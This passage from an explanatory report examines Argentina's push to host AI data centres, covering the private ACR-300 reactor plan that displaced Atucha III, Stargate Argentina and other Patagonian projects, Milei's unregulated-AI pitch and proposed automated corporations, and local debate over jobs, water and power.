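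The government forecast 2,000 direct jobs over the life of the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina announces privately-financed SMR plan*. The officials it quoted talked about investment, employment and steady, clean power, but none mentioned AI. Modern Power Systems' *First SMR deal in Argentina is nuclear investment landmark* noted that Meitner did not give a completion date, and the World Nuclear Association wants the government to clarify whether it still plans the other three units.

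NA-SA had already reserved Meitner's site for Atucha III, a Chinese reactor of about 1,150 MW, and had signed a construction contract with the China National Nuclear Corporation in 2022. China was to finance 85% of the cost. On 23 September 2026 NA-SA's state shareholders dropped the project, citing a lack of funds. At the same meeting they declared Meitner's proposal of "business interest" and authorised a tender for rights over 12 hectares of the land, according to Jornada's *Alineado con EE.UU., el gobierno canceló Atucha III* (2026).

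It is unclear whether this amounts to a cancellation. AgendAR's *Nucleoeléctrica no construirá la 4ª central nuclear con China* (2026), a reprint of an article from the specialist outlet EconoJournal, calls it a suspension, because a company cannot cancel a project that two governments agreed on through diplomatic channels. In practice, a long-term right over the land would make it hard for a later government to revive the Chinese plan on that site.

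Arias complains that Argentina has exchanged "1,120 real megawatts for 300 imaginary ones". The Chinese design is proven, since China already runs several such reactors, while nobody has built an ACR-300. But Atucha III was also uncertain. Twelve years after the first agreements, its Chinese bank loan was still unsettled, and the two sides had changed the reactor type and argued over who would make the fuel.

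### Cost, output and start date

Meitner's price of $1.2 billion for 300 MW, or $4,000 per kilowatt, is remarkably low. EconoJournal compares the project with the BWRX-300, an SMR of the same size that Ontario's public power company is building in Canada with an authorised budget of about $4.2 billion.

| Reactor | Price | Capacity | Price per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR-300, Meitner's proposal | $1.2 billion | 300 MW | $4,000 |
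| Atucha III, by Arias's figures | $9 billion | 1,120 MW | $8,000 |
| BWRX-300 in Ontario | $4.2 billion | 300 MW | $14,000 |
| CAREM, first estimate | $446 million | 29 MW | $15,400 |

It would be surprising if a first reactor, built from a design that lacks detailed engineering, cost less than a third as much as its Canadian counterpart and half as much per kilowatt as a proven Chinese model. Argentine wages are lower than Canadian ones, and the prices may not all cover the same things, which could explain part of the gap. But the $4,000 figure looks more like a target for later units than an estimate for the first.

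The difference would largely decide what a data centre pays for power. If investors want a return of 10% a year and recover their money over 30 years, the reactor would have to earn about $54 per megawatt-hour at Meitner's price, or about $188 at the Canadian price, to pay for its construction, before fuel and staff costs.

A 300 MW reactor that is available 90% of the time would produce about 2.4 TWh a year. This is 21% of the 11.2 TWh that Argentina's nuclear plants generated in 2024, but 1.5% of the country's electricity. The reactor's average output would be 270 MW, just over half of what a 500 MW data centre draws at full load. The four reactors together would produce about 9.5 TWh a year.

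The 2030 target is already out of reach. If the regulator had licensed the reactor at the start of 2027 and work had begun the next day, Meitner's five years would end in early 2032. But the regulator cannot license an unfinished design. If detailed design and review take two or three years, which would be quick for a new reactor, it could plausibly start operating in 2034 or 2035 at the earliest.

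Argentina's record suggests a later date, since Atucha 2 took 33 years to build and CAREM is unfinished after 12. A shortage of public money caused much of that delay, and a fully funded private project could avoid it. But design changes and late documents also delayed CAREM, and such problems are common when building the first reactor of a new design. Any AI data centre that opens in Argentina before the mid-2030s will need another source of power.

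### Private capital and public risk

The government answers doubts about the cost by saying that taxpayers will not bear it. NA-SA's shareholders recorded the project as "100% private capital, without public funds or guarantees". On this view, Ansari's investors would bear the loss if the price tripled. That is a fair answer about construction costs, and the state could not have said the same of CAREM or Atucha 2.

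An industry source told EconoJournal that nobody knew what responsibilities or penalties Meitner would face if financial or engineering problems made it leave the reactor half built. Arias writes that only $50 million has arrived so far, and that US courts in Delaware would shield Ansari if he walked away after digging the foundations. The state would then have an unfinished reactor on its main nuclear site. It would also share the damage through Invap, which has a stake in the project and could see its reputation suffer.

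Critics suspect that NA-SA has arranged the tender to suit Meitner. Under rules that NA-SA changed in 2026, the promoter of a private project can match the best rival offer if its own is within 15%. If it still loses, the winner must compensate it. AgendAR's *Toto Caputo y el lobby nuclear* (2026), another opinion piece, asks what incentive other investors would have to compete. Such terms reward a company for developing an idea that the state then opens to others, but they also discourage rivals from spending money on a serious bid. NA-SA had not published the final tender terms by late October, though it wanted to award the land before the end of the year. The same article reports that Meitner's best-known executive, Teófilo Lacroze, resigned within months of taking the job, without a public explanation.

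The state also has to supply people. Perfil's *El plan nuclear de Milei* (2026) reported that Meitner's announcement came days after a wave of layoffs at the CNEA, and described a brain drain from the public nuclear sector. Sources told the Buenos Aires Herald that, with public salaries frozen, some staff, including members of the CAREM team, were moving to Meitner. This helps the company finish its design, but it takes experienced people from the public bodies that would have to support the reactor for decades.

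The regulator will also need more staff, and the state will have to employ them even if private investors pay for the reactor's design. Argentina has an established nuclear regulator, and the World Nuclear Association rates the country's institutions and infrastructure as moderately to highly ready. But it warns that licensing a new 300 MW design will require "considerable new design-review capability" and steady staffing across the sector.

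## What companies have committed to since 2025

Nobody has opened a large AI data centre in Argentina. The largest project to come out of Milei's campaign to attract US technology companies is Stargate Argentina, a proposed data centre of up to 500 MW in Patagonia. OpenAI signed a letter of intent for it in October 2025, but ten months later the developer was still waiting for a contract. Other companies have since proposed data centres in and around Patagonia, and most of these projects need investors, customers or both.

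### Stargate Argentina

Milei's government announced the project on 10 October 2025, after the president and Reidel met OpenAI executives. It put the investment at up to $25 billion. Sur Energy, an Argentine company, would build the data centre under RIGI in a joint venture with a "leading global cloud infrastructure provider", which the government did not name. OpenAI would be the offtaker, the main customer for the computing capacity, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI, Sur Energy to build massive AI data centre in Patagonia* (2025).

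The Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025) reported a few days later that OpenAI does not plan to put any money into construction. A commitment from OpenAI to buy computing for many years could still be worth a lot to Sur Energy, because banks could lend against the predictable income. A letter of intent gives banks little assurance, because the customer can still withdraw.

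Accounts differ on how far OpenAI has committed itself. The company's own wording is the safest guide and the most tentative. OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the potential opportunity" to take part, according to Corporate Knights' *OpenAI selects Argentina for its first data centre in Latin America*. The Argentine foreign ministry's January 2026 study, *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial*, describes OpenAI as committing to buy the computing capacity. La Nación's *Stargate Argentina ayudará a hacer realidad la visión del presidente Milei* (2025) also mentions a purchase commitment, but for energy.

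In a video message, Altman linked the project to the 2024 talks, saying that when he first met Milei in San Francisco, the president's vision for AI was "unmistakable and strong". La Nación reported that Altman had been working on the project for a year, which would put its start a few months after that meeting. The meeting may well have helped bring about the project, but Altman's praise for Milei at the launch is weak evidence of why OpenAI chose Argentina. In OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity*, Altman called the country a future AI hub "for all of Latin America", a more modest prospect than the world's fourth AI hub that Reidel had described.

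Many Argentines had never heard of Sur Energy, and there was so little public record of the company that some called it a "phantom company". One of its founders, Matías Travizano, had died in a climbing accident the month before, and another, Emiliano Kargieman, became its public face. The Buenos Aires Times first reported that Sur Energy executives had attended the meeting with Milei, then that none had. A draft resolution in the lower house, *Proyecto de Resolución* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), asked several ministries for a full report on the project.

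The planned Patagonia data centre is to run on renewable energy, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI, Argentina partner on massive $25B Patagonia data center* (2025). At full load, it would use electricity equal to just under 3% of Argentina's total generation in 2024, or about a quarter of its wind generation that year. If new turbines averaged half their maximum output, the data centre would need about 1,000 MW of wind capacity, as well as batteries, hydropower or gas for calm days. The reactors Milei announced in 2024 would come too late to help power the first phase.

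Sur Energy first considered sites in Neuquén, Río Negro and Chubut, looking for high-voltage lines and water, the Buenos Aires Times reported. The choice affects the power supply, because Neuquén has hydroelectric dams and gas from Vaca Muerta, while Chubut is better known for wind. By August 2026 Kargieman was working with Neuquén's government to find a site. According to Miller, a Reuters correspondent in Buenos Aires, Kargieman told Bloomberg Línea that "the ball is in OpenAI's court" to sign the definitive contract. When asked whether Argentina's 2027 election was holding OpenAI back, Kargieman said that was a question for the company, which did not respond to Reuters.

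The foreign ministry's study gives the end of 2027 as the date for a first phase of 100 MW. The project looks very unlikely to meet that date. *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* (Jungco, 2026) reports that it still lacked financing and a final agreement in September 2026. By early December, with about a year left, neither company had announced a site, a construction permit or the start of building work.

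### The 2026 offer

Milei renewed his invitation to AI companies in a Financial Times article on 4 June 2026, written with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. The Buenos Aires Times reported that the first pillar of their plan was a "commitment to keep AI unregulated". In October Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the European Union and a growing number of US states had by then adopted new AI rules. This made his warnings about regulation elsewhere more accurate than they had been in 2024. A company that moved its servers to Patagonia would still have to follow the rules of the places where it sells its products.

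Building in sparsely populated Patagonia could also help a company avoid local opposition. By 2026 residents in the United States and Europe were fighting data centres over noise, electricity bills and access to the grid. Marta Złotkowska of Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company planning a data centre in Chubut, told the Associated Press that people in densely populated places argue over who should get the electricity. She said her company had compared locations around the world and Patagonia "came out on top in every category". She was referring to land and power rather than AI law, which Milei mostly talked about.

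The most unusual part of the June offer was the "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents or robots would run. Milei and Sturzenegger compared it to the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which they credited with introducing limited liability. They wanted Buenos Aires to play the role in AI that Amsterdam had played in the age of sail.

Milei sent Congress a bill to change company law to cover automated corporations. According to *What Is Peter Thiel up to in Argentina?*, a hostile opinion piece in New Lines Magazine, the bill defines an automated corporation as one that pursues its business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its "ordinary operation". In November, ABC News still described the idea as a proposal.

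This definition does not settle who would be liable for harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. When a company's assets can't cover the damage it has done, victims can sometimes sue directors who broke the law or neglected their duties. If software makes all the decisions, it may be hard to find a person who was at fault. The words "ordinary operation" allow for human directors, and legislators could require a responsible person, a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Without such a rule, an owner could collect the profits of a risky AI company and leave others with most of its losses.

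The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI "an all-purpose key" to financial, economic and political systems. Milei thanked him and promised a reply that might ease his fears. Milei also wrote that people now had to build "the framework" for benefiting from AI, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it entirely free.

### Visitors and investors

Technology executives visited Argentina more often in 2026. Milei or his aides met representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Oracle and data centre companies, according to visitor logs obtained by the Associated Press. On 7 September Milei received executives from Tesla and DayOne, which specialises in AI infrastructure, according to Perfil's *Milei recibió a directivos de Tesla y DayOne Data* (2026).

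Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, moved to Buenos Aires. In April he met Milei, the foreign and economy ministers and the head of the central bank. New Lines Magazine interprets the move as part of a project of political and economic control, in which Argentina serves as a cheap laboratory. His investment on record is a 1% stake in Vista Energy, an oil producer in Vaca Muerta, which he bought according to a regulatory filing from August.

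Of the companies whose heads Milei met in 2024, only OpenAI has publicly joined a data centre project in Argentina. Google is building a data centre in Uruguay. Apple, Meta and Musk's companies had not announced one in Argentina by early December 2026, and the Associated Press did not name Apple or Meta among the visitors. The Reuters article on Patagonia mentions Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they are building in Chile and Uruguay, but The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports* lists them among the companies looking at the region.

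### The other projects

Argentina's working data centres are small and mostly in Buenos Aires. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) counts 42. Perfil's *El mapa de los data centers de Argentina* (2026) counts 67, including announced projects. The president of Argentina's internet chamber says large technology companies rent space in some existing centres and are considering expansion.

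The new projects are at very different stages. The table lists them roughly from most to least firm, as they stood between September and November 2026.

| Project | Size | Stated cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade zone, Bahía Blanca | 30 MW first stage | Not announced | Work begun on an IT park, power supply agreed, final investment agreements pending |
| Stargate Argentina | 100 MW first phase, up to 500 MW | Up to $25 billion | Letter of intent, no contract or confirmed site |
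| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW first stage | $3 billion | Leasing land, no customer, seeking investors |
| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW first stage | $1.4 billion | Seeking investors |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | Up to 500 MW | Almost $900 million for electrical works alone | Gas power on offer, no developer |
| Crusoe | Not announced | Not announced | Asked for talks |

The project at Bahía Blanca, a port city in the south of Buenos Aires province, is the smallest and the only one where Miller reports construction. Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's largest power companies, has agreed to supply the electricity.

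Green Capital is leasing almost 1,300 square kilometres south of Trelew for wind and solar farms. It talks of eventually reaching 3,000 MW, which would use about 26 TWh a year at full load, equal to 17% of Argentina's 2024 generation. The company plans to apply for an investment regime in 2027, and RIGI closes to applications that July.

Pampa wants another company to build a data center next to its Loma de la Lata gas plant. It began studying the idea after receiving inquiries in early 2026 and hopes to reach initial agreements by the end of the year. Those interested want to start with a pilot of 20 to 40 MW, less than a tenth of the 500 MW reported in headlines. A pilot is a sensible way to test a new location, but its size also suggests they have limited confidence in this one.

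Crusoe may matter more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because it helped build OpenAI's main data centre campus in Texas. Foreign ministry records show that in 2026 it asked for a meeting with energy officials about investments with US government backing. The records do not connect this request with Stargate Argentina.

Stargate Argentina would cost $50 million per megawatt, against $10 million for Green Capital and about $12 million for FlexDomes. Most likely, the Stargate figure includes the chips, while the others mainly cover buildings and power. Green Capital, for example, intends to lease its data centre to technology companies, which might bring their own computers. At Green Capital's price per megawatt, construction would account for only about $5 billion of Stargate's $25 billion. Most of the rest would go on imported equipment.

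Many investors are waiting to see how Argentina's politics develop. Luis Schilling of iMasons, an association of people who work in digital infrastructure, has postponed a company tour of Patagonian sites three times, most recently to February 2027. He said the companies "would feel more comfortable if Milei was re-elected". Hadassa Lutz of the advisory firm Cloud2Ground told Reuters that some are also watching the Súper RIGI. Investors waiting for the next election result do not yet fully trust the schemes' promise of stability.

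### Argentina and its neighbours

Companies have moved faster in neighbouring countries. Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile, and in May 2026 Paraguay announced plans for one with Taiwanese backing. Global Voices counts 66 data centre projects in Chile in 2026, up from six in 2017, and 10 data centres in Uruguay. Argentina has 42, but these counts don't distinguish between a small server building in Buenos Aires and an Amazon complex.

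Power capacity is a better measure of scale. In October 2025 the largest data centre in Latin America was a 61 MW facility in São Paulo, according to the Buenos Aires Times. Stargate Argentina, planned for Patagonia, would have eight times that capacity.

The foreign ministry's study is little help in assessing capacity. It compares Argentina with Brazil, Chile and Uruguay only on national AI strategies, such as Brazil's plan to develop language models in Portuguese. Its evidence for Argentina's digital infrastructure includes home internet speeds and the share of households with a computer, which matter to people using AI but hardly matter to the owner of a 500 MW data centre.

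The study is more convincing on Patagonia's natural advantages, which are wind, cold air and room to expand. It also claims that the region is close to high-voltage lines and to fibre-optic rings linking the Atlantic and the Pacific, but a nearby power line is useful only if it has spare capacity. Investors are less impressed. Jungco writes that Patagonia needs major upgrades to both its grid and its network connections, and Lutz said that "saying you have power is not enough".

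Several developers want to avoid the grid problem by generating power on site. Green Capital would use wind and sun, and Pampa would use gas. They would still need data cables, because serving distant users requires fast, reliable connections, preferably by more than one route. Chile and other neighbours are already promoting their growing fibre links to US technology companies. In July 2026 Argentina's communications agency said it intended to create a second landing station for undersea cables to make Patagonia more attractive.

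### Jobs, resources and safeguards

Large data centres have provoked less opposition in Argentina than in the United States, mainly because Argentina does not have any yet, but debate has begun. In *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion piece in Perfil, Adrián Genesir calls Argentines the caretakers of other people's AI and asks how much of the $25 billion would stay in the country.

Little of the investment would stay as wages. Kargieman expects construction to employ thousands of people, but the finished data centre would need only about 100, mostly for maintenance, which works out to $250 million of investment per permanent job. He says, "The direct employment to be created is not the reason for doing it." The foreign ministry expects wider benefits for companies that make turbines, transformers and other electrical equipment. Those gains depend on the developers buying locally, and RIGI makes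 this less likely by letting them import equipment duty-free. Supporters of data centres also point to local tax revenue, which will depend on what provinces and towns can still charge under the investment schemes.

Alan Rocha Varsanyi of the environmental group Observatorio Petrolero Sur objects that companies would export the computing capacity to wherever they need it. Milei's proposed incentives do not require them to reserve any for Argentina. OpenAI's answer is its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, which would bring its tools to Argentine government agencies and research institutions, and which Altman described as "putting AI into the hands of people across Argentina". This does not really answer the objection, because people can use ChatGPT without a data centre nearby. A better answer is that exporting computing can earn dollars as exporting gas does, though how much Argentina keeps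 depends on taxes, wages and local suppliers.

Kargieman says Stargate would use a closed circuit, which recirculates water around the servers instead of letting it evaporate. This can greatly reduce water use, but it takes more electricity because fans and chillers have to remove the heat. The extra electricity needed is lower in a cold climate. Residents may find it difficult to check such promises because the incentives do not require companies to disclose their water and energy use. Applicants to the Súper RIGI would have to show officials, though not necessarily the public, that local supplies are safe.

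Developers answer fears about the electricity supply by promising to supply their own power. Green Capital aims to stay off the national grid, and Pampa would burn gas from nearby fields. The projects in the table that have stated a size would draw about 1,450 MW, counting Stargate and Pampa at their full 500 MW and the others at their first stage. If they ran constantly, they would use 12.7 TWh a year, about 8% of national generation. The real total could be lower, since Pampa might supply one of the other projects. Private gas plants would spare the grid but add emissions and conflict with Stargate Argentina's clean image. Mapuche Indigenous families live around Loma de la Lata and have clashed with energy companies before.

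Academics and civil society groups criticise the lack of a comprehensive framework for data protection, transparency and liability in AI. Milei replies that early regulation would be "premature and misguided" because nobody yet understands the technology well enough. That argument is reasonable against detailed technical rules but weaker against basic liability rules, which determine who pays when something goes wrong and do not require legislators to predict how AI will develop. The foreign ministry's own study presents Argentina's 2019 national AI plan as part of the groundwork for becoming a hub, and one of that plan's objectives was to develop a regulatory framework.
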